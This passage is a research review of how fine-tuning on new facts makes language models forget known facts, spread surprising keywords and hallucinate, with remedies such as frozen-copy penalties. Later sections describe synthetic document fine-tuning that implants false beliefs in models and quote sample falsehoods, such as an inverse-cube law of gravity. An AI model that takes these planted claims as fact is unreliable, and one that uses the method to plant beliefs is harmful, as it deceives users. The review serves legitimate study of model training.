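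These averages understate the damage, because the model could not have answered a third of the test questions in any case. After training on Unknown facts alone, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 95.6 percent at the best stopping point and 55.8 percent after 50 passes. After training on HighlyKnown facts alone, the figures were 98.7 and 98.4 percent. But MaybeKnown facts were the best training data overall, because training on them raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions from 60.1 to 69.9 percent.

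Stopping early works well for a trainer who only wants the model to learn a format, but not for one who wants it to learn the facts, because training ends before the model has learned them. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing every Unknown answer with "I don't know", which has the same limitation. Accuracy on the questions the model answered then stayed at 61.8 percent however long training lasted, but the model left more than 40 percent of all questions unanswered.

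Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 for the kinds in training. Learning where some places are could thus make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to answer without grounds. However, they had tested only one model, and a later study that Gekhman co-wrote favoured a different explanation.

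### Separating the format from the facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* to test whether a model could learn the new facts without losing the old ones. Their training set had 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions from EntityQuestions, and left out the two middle grades. The questions covered four relations: the country of a place, the capital of a country, and the language and country of origin of a creative work. To measure forgetting, they held out other HighlyKnown facts from the same four relations.

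In the first pass or two, the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out known facts reached 93 percent. As it then learned the new facts, eventually 95 percent of them, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points to 78 percent. The fall levelled off once the model had almost no new facts left to learn. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the Unknown questions, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96 percent throughout. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, adding the Unknown questions lowered held-out accuracy by 11 to 12 points.

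Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less firmly. The small model's accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64 to 43 percent. WeaklyKnown facts were an exception, because training on the known questions alone cut accuracy from roughly 16 percent to 4 or 5, while training on the full mixture left it at about 14. Leaving new facts out of the data therefore does not protect everything a model knows. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy recall may make harder recall less accessible.

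They next tried training only part of the network. Each layer of these models has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward blocks to storing facts.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known training questions | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
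| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, without Unknown questions | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention blocks prevented the model from both learning new facts and forgetting old ones. When Kaplan and colleagues trained just two of the three matrices in each feed-forward block, the model learned 24 percent of the new facts, and held-out accuracy was 88 percent, between the two extremes. Forgetting thus seems to depend mainly on how much the model learns, whichever weights are trained. Results from the two larger models support this reading. They still learned enough new facts to cause forgetting when all the attention weights were trained, and preventing it required training just one attention matrix per layer, so training only the attention layers does not prevent forgetting in every model.

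### The frozen-copy penalty

To keep the learning and avoid the loss, Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's predictions. They first trained the model for one pass on the known questions, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy that they never updated again. They then trained on known and Unknown questions together, minimising

L = L_task + λ L_copy

L_copy = (1/n) Σⱼ τ² KL(softmax(cⱼ/τ) ‖ softmax(zⱼ/τ))

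L_task is the usual next-token loss. The sum is over the n token positions j in the target text and is averaged over the training batch. The logits are cⱼ for the frozen copy and zⱼ for the model in training. The weight λ was 1. The temperature τ was 0.5, which sharpens both distributions and so concentrates the penalty on the most probable tokens. The frozen copy processes the same training examples as the model, so the method needs no stored data about old facts.

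One might expect this penalty to block learning, since the frozen copy does not know the new facts either. The gradients show why it does not. Take λ and τ both equal to 1, and let p be the model's probabilities at some position, q the copy's, and y the target. The task loss contributes p − y to the gradient on the logits, and the penalty contributes p − q. The two cancel when

p = (y + q) / 2

Suppose the right answer for an unfamiliar town is Greece, and the frozen copy gives Greece a probability of 0.02 and Italy 0.6. Training with the penalty then settles at 0.51 for Greece and 0.30 for Italy. The model now answers correctly because Greece ranks first, but Italy keeps half its earlier probability. Ordinary training would keep pushing Greece towards 1 and everything else towards 0. Acquisition is measured here by whether the top answer is right, which doesn't show that a model trained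 with the penalty may be much less confident of its new facts.

With the penalty, held-out accuracy ended at 90.8 percent, about 2 points below its peak. The model learned 93.4 percent of the new facts, compared with 94.6 percent in standard training. The penalty also worked in the larger models, which finished within 2 or 3 points of the runs without Unknown questions. The results depended on when the copy was made. A copy made before any training had not learned the question format, so using it slowed learning and gave the lowest held-out accuracy of all the copies tried. Copies made after more than one pass had already begun to forget. A larger λ protected old facts better but slowed the learning of new ones.

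Kaplan and colleagues compared this with methods that restrain the weights instead of the predictions. An L2 penalty pulls every weight back towards its value in the frozen copy. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls hardest on the weights that seem most important for old knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that importance from the known training questions because they did not have the pretraining data. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. The table shows each method at its best setting.

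| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Frozen-copy penalty | 90.8% | 93.4% |

A stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9 percent, but the model learned only 44.4 percent of the new facts. With LoRA, the model forgot slightly less at rank 64 than at rank 16. In Zheng and colleagues' earlier tests of general abilities, however, higher ranks did more damage, so the best rank may depend on which kind of damage a trainer wants to avoid.

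Most fine-tuning data does not consist of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses in which facts appear only in passing. They then tested it on 229 held-out facts that it had known well. Accuracy started at about 82 percent. During standard training it peaked at 86.9 percent, then fell to 79.5 percent. It ended at 85.2 percent with the frozen-copy penalty and 86.0 percent with attention-only training. Standard training lost 7.4 points from the peak, or about 17 questions, but only about six questions from the start, so the damage was much milder than in the main experiment.

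Another model compared the responses with Alpaca's reference answers. It preferred the responses in 38.8 percent of cases before training, 50.5 percent after standard training, 52.3 percent after training with the penalty and 47.2 percent after attention-only training. The figure varied by a point or so between repeated evaluations, so the penalty did not noticeably reduce the quality of the responses. The effect of such penalties on general abilities, such as writing code, needs separate testing.

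### Three explanations and a test

Kaplan and colleagues considered three reasons why learning new facts might damage old ones. First, the model might be copying the behaviour of answering whether or not it has grounds to, since every training example rewards it for producing an answer. In that case, unknown facts should do similar harm whatever they are about. Second, the model might have limited capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. The harm should then be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. Third, the model might represent similar things in similar ways, so that changing its answer about one changes its answers about the others. This interference should damage only facts about things similar to those in the new facts.

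To tell these apart, they taught the model the countries of invented places and varied the names. Some names resembled city names and were made by a program that split real place names into tokens and recombined them, so that Bergamo and Pasadena became Bergadena. Others were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both kinds of name had the same question wording and the same set of real countries as possible answers. The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the model learned all of them in every case.

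With random identifiers, the model lost between 0 and 4 points on held-out known facts, even after training on a million new facts. With city-like names, it lost several points at the smallest scale and 39 points at a million. This difference is hard to explain by a simple capacity limit, because the model had to store a million facts in both cases. It also counts against a general habit of guessing as the cause, because both sets gave the model equal practice answering questions about things it did not know.

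Kaplan and colleagues then made the names gradually less city-like by replacing one or two tokens with pieces of random identifiers. Before training, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They then taught the model 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

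| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The type of answer made little difference. With a million facts, the loss was 38 to 41 points for city-like names and 4 points for identifiers, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or codes.

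The model's internal representations of the held-out cities also shifted. In a middle layer, they moved by about 5 percent, measured as cosine distance, while the model learned the question format. After that, they stopped moving with random identifiers but drifted to about 11 percent with city-like names. The frozen-copy penalty kept the shift near 5 percent even with city-like names.

These results make interference the best of the three explanations for this kind of forgetting, but a narrower version of the copying explanation is still possible. A model that learned to guess about anything resembling a town name, but not about anything resembling a code, would show much the same pattern. The names also don't distinguish overlap in meaning from overlap in spelling. Kaplan and colleagues call the overlap semantic, but Bergadena resembles real cities mostly because it contains pieces of their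 names.

### How learning about Bergadena can change Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of similarity by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each subject x has a vector kₓ, its key, and each possible answer y has a vector u_y. The memory is a matrix that adds up one product for every stored fact:

W = Σₓ u_f(x) kₓᵀ

where f(x) is the stored answer for x. To answer a question about x, the model computes a score for each candidate y and picks the highest:

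s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

s_y(x) = Σₓ′ (u_y · u_f(x′)) (kₓ′ · kₓ)

The last factor is the overlap between the keys of two subjects. If all keys were perpendicular, every term except the one for x would vanish, and recall would be perfect. In a real model keys overlap, so every stored fact slightly affects the answers about other subjects.

Now train the model on the new fact that Bergadena is in Greece. As with the logits earlier, the gradient of the loss on each score is the predicted probability minus the target. Each score depends on W through u_yᵀ W k, so one training step with learning rate η changes the matrix by

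ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

where ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for Bergadena. The step adds another product of an answer and a key, just like the ones already in the memory. Its effect on a question about Milan is

Δs_y(Milan) = u_yᵀ ΔW k_Milan = η × [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

The bracket gives the strength of the push on answer y, and the last factor gives the share of that push that reaches Milan. Suppose the answer vectors are perpendicular, they and the key for Bergadena have length 1, and the model gives Bergadena a probability of 0.02 for Greece and 0.6 for Italy. The step then raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 0.98η and lowers Italy's by 0.6η. If the overlap with Milan is 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by about 0.69η and Italy's falls by 0.42η, so Greece gains about 1.1η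 on Italy. If the overlap is zero, as it would ideally be for a random identifier, the scores for Milan don't change.

One step will rarely make the model forget where Milan is. Italy starts with a lead over the next country, called the margin, m. The direct push from each new fact also fades as the model learns it. But answer vectors are only roughly perpendicular, so each new fact also nudges the scores of other countries up or down more or less at random. In a space of d dimensions, these random nudges accumulate like the steps of a random walk, to a typical size of about

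η √(S/d), where S = Σⱼ (kⱼ · k_Milan)²

S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with Milan. The chance that the model forgets Milan depends on how the margin m compares with S. This chance rises with the number of new facts, their overlap with Milan and the learning rate, and falls as the margin grows. A smaller margin would explain why fine-tuning damages MaybeKnown facts more than HighlyKnown ones.

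The derivation also suggests why penalties on the weights prevent so little damage. The size of ΔW depends only on the new fact, so limiting it restrains harmless changes as much as harmful ones. The frozen-copy penalty instead limits changes in the scores, and the overlap that would spread the damage to Milan also spreads this restraint to it. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by applying the penalty to only 76 tokens at each position, about 0.05 percent of the vocabulary. The loss on held-out facts fell from about 10 points to 3 when these were the tokens to which the frozen copy assigned the highest probability, but stayed at about 10 when they were chosen at random.

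The account predicts the order of the losses but not their size. It assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, although they moved in the experiments. It also assumes that each new fact has a different answer and that none shares the old fact's answer, but the experiments reused the same countries. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and draw only qualitative conclusions.

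Putting the measured similarities straight into the formula sometimes predicts even the order of the damage incorrectly. For a million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, S is at least 200,000. For ten thousand city-like names, S is at most 10,000, because a squared cosine cannot exceed 1. Yet the million identifiers cause a drop of at most 4 points, while the ten thousand names cause a drop of 10.3. Perhaps the model's representations all share a large component that is mostly unrelated to the particular subject, which would make identifiers look more similar to cities than their keys really are. The account is therefore most convincing for comparisons between different kinds of names at the same number of facts.

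Palit and colleagues built a similar memory to study forgetting that later reverses itself. The answers do matter in their version, because the effect appears only when the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary.

### Attention and wording

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the damage in the attention blocks (*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*). They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on documents about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those people and tested it on the other 1,000. In some runs, they replaced all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as major, with questions about the 1,000 people the model had never met. Accuracy on that attribute for the test people fell by more than half compared with training on known people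 only. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real facts from EntityQuestions fell less.

As the share of unknown people rose, the model attended less to the name in the question when it began its answer, and its accuracy also fell. To test whether the drop in attention caused the drop in accuracy, Dang and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the output of the attention blocks close to the original. This substantially reduced the damage to the affected attribute and to the real facts. But on the real facts and the untouched attributes, attention to the name fell further than it had without the penalty, so the amount of attention cannot fully explain the damage.

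The harm was greatest when an attribute had no known examples left. At the same number of unknown examples, accuracy was consistently lower if Dang and colleagues also removed the remaining known people from that attribute. They conclude that a completely unfamiliar kind of fact is more disruptive than a mixture of known and unknown examples. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li showed with their biographies that a model can store a fact without being able to use it to answer a question. A model that is never trained to answer questions about the majors it knows may still store them, but do badly because it has not learned to extract them.

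They also found that the damage spread mainly between questions that shared words, whether or not the questions had the same meaning. They trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, then tested it on variants that changed the wording, the meaning or both. Accuracy on the original kind of question fell by 25.6 points. With similar wording, it fell by 18.8 points when the meaning was the same and 16.6 when it was different. With different wording, it fell by only 6.7 and 5.9 points respectively. The effect of shared wording could help explain why Gekhman and colleagues, whose questions all followed short templates, saw losses on relations that were not in the training data.

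### Mixing in facts the model already knows

Continuing to train a model on old facts while it learns new ones works well for preserving the particular facts it practises. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the identifiers of 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing genes, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". Before training, the model knew the identifiers of 43 terms, of which 22 were in the training data and 21 were not. Over 20 passes through the training data, it got 24 of the 43 wrong at least once. At any given point, a term in the training data was about a tenth as likely to go wrong as one outside it.

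These terms are ordinary phrases and their answers are codes. This combination also led to heavy losses in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. The count of 24 includes terms that the model got wrong once and later recovered, so it overstates permanent loss.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also looked at latent knowledge, meaning that the model gave the right identifier at least once in 50 random attempts before training. In a second vocabulary, which describes disease symptoms, the model learned terms with latent knowledge in 2.9 passes on average and the rest in 11.4. Latent knowledge did not appear to protect the 43 known terms from being lost, but 43 terms are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction.

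Dang and colleagues found that practising some old facts can protect others. They trained a model on unknown people and saved some questions about known people for the end. When these questions made up 20 percent of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on real facts was slightly higher. Mixing the same questions in throughout was less effective. The late questions also helped with attributes they did not cover, so they did more than refresh particular facts. However, most of these runs lasted three passes, and Dang and colleagues describe 20 as enough to learn most of the new facts. The method may therefore be better at repairing how a model answers than at preserving old knowledge alongside a large body of new knowledge.

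Results with LoRA are less encouraging. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts at rank 1, the lowest possible. For each new fact they added zero, one or ten known facts, or the same numbers of paraphrases. They then regraded the model's knowledge of about 21,000 facts. With 3,000 new facts, adding ten known facts for each reduced the number of old facts that dropped to a lower grade, but the model learned only 48 percent of the new facts, compared with 98 percent without the known ones. Fewer old facts may have dropped simply because the model learned so little. Adding one known fact per new fact was a better compromise, because the model learned 92 percent of the new facts and slightly fewer old facts dropped to a lower grade than with none.

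With 500 new facts in the training data, adding more known facts did not reduce the damage. The model went from always right to never right on 802 facts when there was one known fact for each new one, and on 1,134 when there were ten.

Two of their observations look more like a change in behaviour than interference between similar names. Before fine-tuning, the model declined to answer about 15 percent of the questions, for instance by saying that it could find no information. After training on ten or more new facts, it almost never declined. Some models trained on ten new facts also gave the same answer to a large number of questions. The French town of Alençon came up 9,393 times, although the most common correct answer in the dataset, Animalia, was correct for only 661 questions.

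Guessing about unfamiliar things and losing familiar facts are different failures and may well have different causes. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, studied guessing, and used "hallucination" to mean any false claim rather than a lost fact. They took 3,468 ordinary conversations and checked whether Qwen3-4B, before further training, could recall each factual claim in the model answers. Another model then rewrote the answers to remove the claims Qwen3-4B could not recall, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained. About 79 percent of the factual claims were kept.

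After fine-tuning on the original conversations, the model wrote short biographies of real people in which Wikipedia supported 36 percent of the claims. Fine-tuning on conversations rewritten to remove unfamiliar claims raised this to 56 percent, mostly because the model refused more often. It declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 before, and the total number of supported claims fell by half. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the model trained on the original conversations had made things up.

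## Surprising and false statements: how far a new fact spreads

A model that has learned a new fact should be able to use it wherever it is relevant. If it learns that cakes bake at 450°F, its recipes, oven settings and kitchen safety advice should all change. But the same training may also make it bring up baking when a user asks about something else. To study both the wanted and unwanted spread, researchers have taught models surprising or plainly false statements, which are easy to recognise when they appear in unrelated answers.

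### One odd text and its keyword

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied what a model learns from a single text. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts. Each text leads up to one of twelve keywords (three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods). The 110 texts for each keyword come in eleven styles, from true facts and boring stories to false encyclopedia entries and shuffled words. For example, vermilion is the colour of joy in one text, and a compass needle points to the nearest haggis in another.

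Each Outlandish text had its own training run, with the ordinary next-token loss. The model trained on either Alpaca's instructions and responses or Wikipedia articles, in batches of eight examples. The Outlandish text replaced one example in each of 20 consecutive batches for Alpaca, or 40 for Wikipedia. After learning that vermilion is the colour of joy, the model also described human skin, sand and polluted water as vermilion.

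Sun and colleagues call this effect priming, a term from psychology. They measure it with the score

S = average over c of [p_after(w | c) / p_before(w | c)]

where w is the keyword and c is a prompt on the same theme that has nothing to do with the text, such as one about the colour of sand. Suppose that training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.0001 to 0.01 for sand, and from 0.0002 to 0.004 for polluted water. The two ratios are 100 and 20, so the score is 60. A score of 1 would mean no priming. The same ratio for the text's own wording gives a memorisation score.

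A model can have a high score and still rarely say the keyword. In this made-up example, it would call sand vermilion only once in a hundred answers. However, Sun and colleagues found that models used the keyword more often in sampled text when scores were higher, and that the keyword often displaced an answer the model had been confident about. Priming was much weaker when the prompt was about a different theme, such as countries or jobs.

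### Predicting the spread

Sun and colleagues tested eight measurements available before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on the whole text. The probability that the model gave the keyword in context predicted priming best. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, while more probable ones caused very little. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. Texts with the same keyword share the same test prompts, and therefore the same starting probabilities in the score, so the pattern among these texts cannot come from some words being rarer than others.

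The pattern appeared after only three exposures, even when they were 20 batches apart. When the model learned two texts on different themes in the same run, each caused as much priming as it did alone. The link between the keyword's probability and priming was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data.

One possible reason for the link is that a less probable word needs a larger change in its logit, as with "Trieste" earlier. Priming did rise together with memorisation over the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say that they do not yet understand the mechanism. Interference of the kind Kaplan and colleagues found between similar place names could explain why priming mostly stays within a theme, but not why it depends on the keyword's probability.

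### Rewriting the text or trimming the update

The first remedy, stepping-stone rewriting, changes the training text. The trainer looks for a keyword with a very low probability and asks another model to rewrite the passage, keeping its content but putting explanations and a closely related word before the keyword. One Outlandish text claims that a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version says that the banana is not its usual yellow but a bright red-orange, "more accurately described as vermilion", so the word is no longer very surprising when the model reaches it.

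Sun and colleagues tried stepping-stone rewriting on the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword. Texts chosen for extreme results would probably cause less priming on a second run anyway, but stepping-stone rewriting reduced priming more than ordinary rewording of the same texts or adding the claim's consequences did. This is fairly good evidence that the keyword's improbability causes priming rather than merely accompanying it. But the rewriting moves some of the surprise to "red-orange", and the score counts only "vermilion", so it would not detect if the model started calling sand red-orange instead. Sun and colleagues suggest that later versions of the measure should include related words.

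The second remedy, ignore-k, leaves the text alone and discards part of the update. After 20 training steps, the trainer subtracts each weight's old value from its new one, finds the largest k percent of these changes within each group of parameters, and cancels them:

w_final = w_old + m × (w_trained − w_old)

Here m is 0 for the cancelled changes and 1 for the rest. Sun and colleagues found the method by accident. They first kept only the largest 15 percent of the changes, which preserved both memorisation and priming. When they kept the next-largest 15 percent instead, priming fell, so they tried cancelling only the largest changes. Cancelling the largest 4 percent had a mild effect, and they settled on 8 percent.

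| Model | Median fall in priming, stepping-stone | Fall in priming, ignore-k |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 75% | 96% (median) |
| Gemma 2B | about 50% | about 70% |
| Llama 7B | about 50% | about 50% |

The models still memorised the texts with either remedy, and ignore-k did not make PaLM 2 worse at predicting Wikipedia text. The falls in priming are less dramatic than they look, because the score is a ratio. A 96 percent fall takes a score of 100 down to 4, but a 50 percent fall takes it only to 50, so Llama still showed a good deal of priming. The memorisation score covers only the keyword in its original context, so it does not show whether the model could answer a new question about the banana. Nobody knows why cancelling the largest changes removes more priming than memory, though Sun and colleagues see a possible parallel with gradient clipping, which limits how much a model can learn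 from any one example.

### False facts in thousands of documents

A trainer who wants a model to act on a new fact usually needs much more than one text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning, a form of document training that uses a large collection of model-written texts that all treat the same claim as true. They started with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. A language model then proposed document types, such as textbooks and news articles, and specific ideas for each type. It wrote the documents and revised them once. The main experiments trained Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

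The researchers taught each model one of 24 false facts, which fell into four groups. Some concerned events after the model's cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others contradicted recent events that the model could have read about. The "subtle" facts were technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The "egregious" ones contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

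#### Does the belief carry over?

Three tests measured whether the new fact spread to tasks where it should matter. For the claim about cakes, the model might have to write code for a smart oven, explain temperature safety in commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer was consistent with the false claim or with the truth. Slocum and colleagues left out ambiguous answers, so the reported rates cover only answers that clearly fitted one or the other.

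Models trained on documents used the false facts widely in all three tests, although less so with egregious facts in the practical tasks. A persuasive system prompt also worked, but AlphaEdit, a method that overwrites individual associations in a model's weights, did not. At a fixed total of 40,000 texts, paraphrases of the original description did about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on indirect ones. Most of the false claims about events after the model's cutoff were that some surprising event had not happened, and the model often agreed with them even before this training, so success with that group is less impressive.

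Smaller models do not always extend a new belief to the right statements. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a study of two Llama 3 models, uses a probe to estimate how true a model considers a statement. After training on false baking advice, the eight-billion-parameter model's average score for the advice rose by 0.38, but its score for statements that should follow from the advice fell by 0.02. When the false claim was that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location, the average score rose by 0.54 for the claim and 0.16 for its implications. The three-billion-parameter model's scores for the implications rose in all three experiments, but its scores for unrelated statements also changed. Each experiment used only 20 statements of each kind, but the results suggest that wide spread in a small model is not necessarily a sign of better understanding.

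#### Does it survive a challenge?

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the beliefs would survive being challenged. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Beliefs learned from documents mostly survived, and the trained models sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Beliefs given in a system prompt often did not survive, although the same prompts had worked well in the practical tasks.

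Longer reasoning did not help much either. Qwen3-32B kept its false beliefs with up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and changed position partway through in at most about 10 percent of cases. In one answer, it wrote that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but then chose 450°F. Perhaps models have not learned to use extra reasoning to question their beliefs.

Training failed mainly on egregious facts. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the untrained model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted success fairly well, with an r² of about 0.6 on most tests, and better than the model's own rating of the fact's plausibility. Egregious facts also needed more material. Belief usually appeared with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and repeating 2,000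 documents for the full training time worked for the more plausible facts. But for one egregious fact, this repetition lowered belief measured with open questions from 80 to 50 percent.

An improbable statement thus seems both to spread further into irrelevant contexts and to be harder to establish in relevant ones. Sun and colleagues' experiments showed the first effect for improbable keywords, and the experiments here showed the second for improbable facts. Sun and colleagues measured the probability of one word, whereas the experiments here measured the content of whole answers, so the results do not show that one process explains both effects.

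#### Does it look true from the inside?

A linear probe can test whether a model's activations for an implanted claim resemble those for claims it already treats as true. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted facts. Except for the egregious facts, it classified most of the false versions as true and the true versions as false. But beliefs from a system prompt also passed this test, and the model abandoned those when challenged, so passing is weak evidence that a belief is firm.

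They therefore designed a stricter test. They taught Llama 3.1 8B 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts that were not in the training documents, and trained a probe to tell true from false on all topics except the one they were testing. The probe picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Its successes do not necessarily mean that the model disbelieved those facts, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text does, and the probe may have picked up on that.

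### Why consistency matters more than realism

Slocum and colleagues tested how the quality of training documents affects whether a model believes a claim. They started with poor documents, which contradicted the intended story, stated the claim vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude fix one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents consistent and having them state the claim directly increased belief substantially, while making them realistic increased it much less. Whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent made no difference.

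The training objective probably explains this. Next-token training rewards the model for predicting "450" after a phrase about oven temperature, regardless of who supposedly wrote the sentence. Documents that give different temperatures train the model toward different answers, and most of the tokens in vague documents are about something else. Leaving out the writer's name doesn't make the documents less consistent or less focused on the temperature.

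Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened belief in egregious facts but hardly affected belief in the others, although the model could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy when asked. Training was much less effective when it used example conversations that began with the false account and an instruction to pretend it was true. Without that instruction, the trained model did not believe the claim.

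Slocum and colleagues think the model learned to play a role instead of changing its beliefs. It could also have answered from the account in the prompt without storing anything, much as a model can translate a sentence without learning the fact in it. Answering from the prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because another version of the warning also summarised the false account, and the model still believed the plausible facts.

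### Mentioning the fact when nobody asked

Training on so many documents about one subject also led models to mention it where it wasn't relevant. One of the false facts was that an expert committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Without precautions, a model trained on this could bring up Relyvrio when a user asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. The spread did not depend on whether the model took the fact to be true. When Slocum and colleagues asked models what they had recently learned, the models named the implanted subject about as often when asked for true information as when asked for false information.

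Mixing in an equal number of web texts reduced unwanted mentions of the subject, since the model had to keep predicting text on other subjects. It also helped to begin every synthetic document with a short marker that was excluded from the loss. The model then learned to predict the subject after the marker rather than everywhere, but it still answered relevant questions according to the false fact without the marker. A KL penalty that kept the model close to its original predictions on web text also reduced unwanted mentions, but only when it was very strong, and it worked less well than the marker. Even with the best combination, the trained models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

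The same precautions can also limit how far a fact spreads when the trainer wants it to spread. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe models at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that could state a new fact when asked but ignored it during tasks where it mattered. To make the facts come up more readily, they left out the marker and, in some experiments, the web text. They also wrote documents closer to the task. For example, a model that will edit TypeScript code might learn more from documents about a regulation's effect on TypeScript than from general documents about the regulation. This is more targeted than making the fact come up everywhere, but it requires the trainer to know how people will use the model.

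Højmark and Scheurer also saw damage to the models' general behaviour. In 2 to 10 percent of its responses, gpt-oss-120b kept going after its answer should have ended, producing random tokens or text resembling a web page. Kimi K2.5 almost never did this. Some of their trained models scored worse on tests of instruction following and general knowledge.

### Effects on other true and false statements

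Learning one falsehood might make a model worse at distinguishing truth from falsehood in general. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests this with 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China". The probe scores each statement from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model appears to treat it as true. The table shows the results for the eight-billion-parameter model.

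| Training data | Average score, true statements | Average score, false statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False baking advice | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| A false new dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics that varies by location | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with an assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
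| Correct mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The gap narrowed after training on each of the false facts, even when the probe was refitted to the trained model. But training on correct mathematics problems narrowed it more than training on the false baking advice did, so falsehood is not the only possible cause. Perhaps any training on unusual material can have this effect. A narrower gap between average scores also does not necessarily mean more errors. A gap of 0.67 is still wide, and a suitable cut-off might separate the true statements from the false ones as well as before.

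Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that training models on a false fact made them more likely to call other fictional things real. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact, then asked each copy whether various things were real or fictional and compared its probabilities for the two words. For invented things unrelated to the training, such as a mineral called orrenite, the average probability of "real" rose from 0.008 to 0.343. For well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts, it rose only from 0.002 to 0.063, and for real things it remained as high as before. The models' scores on three general benchmarks did not measurably change, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

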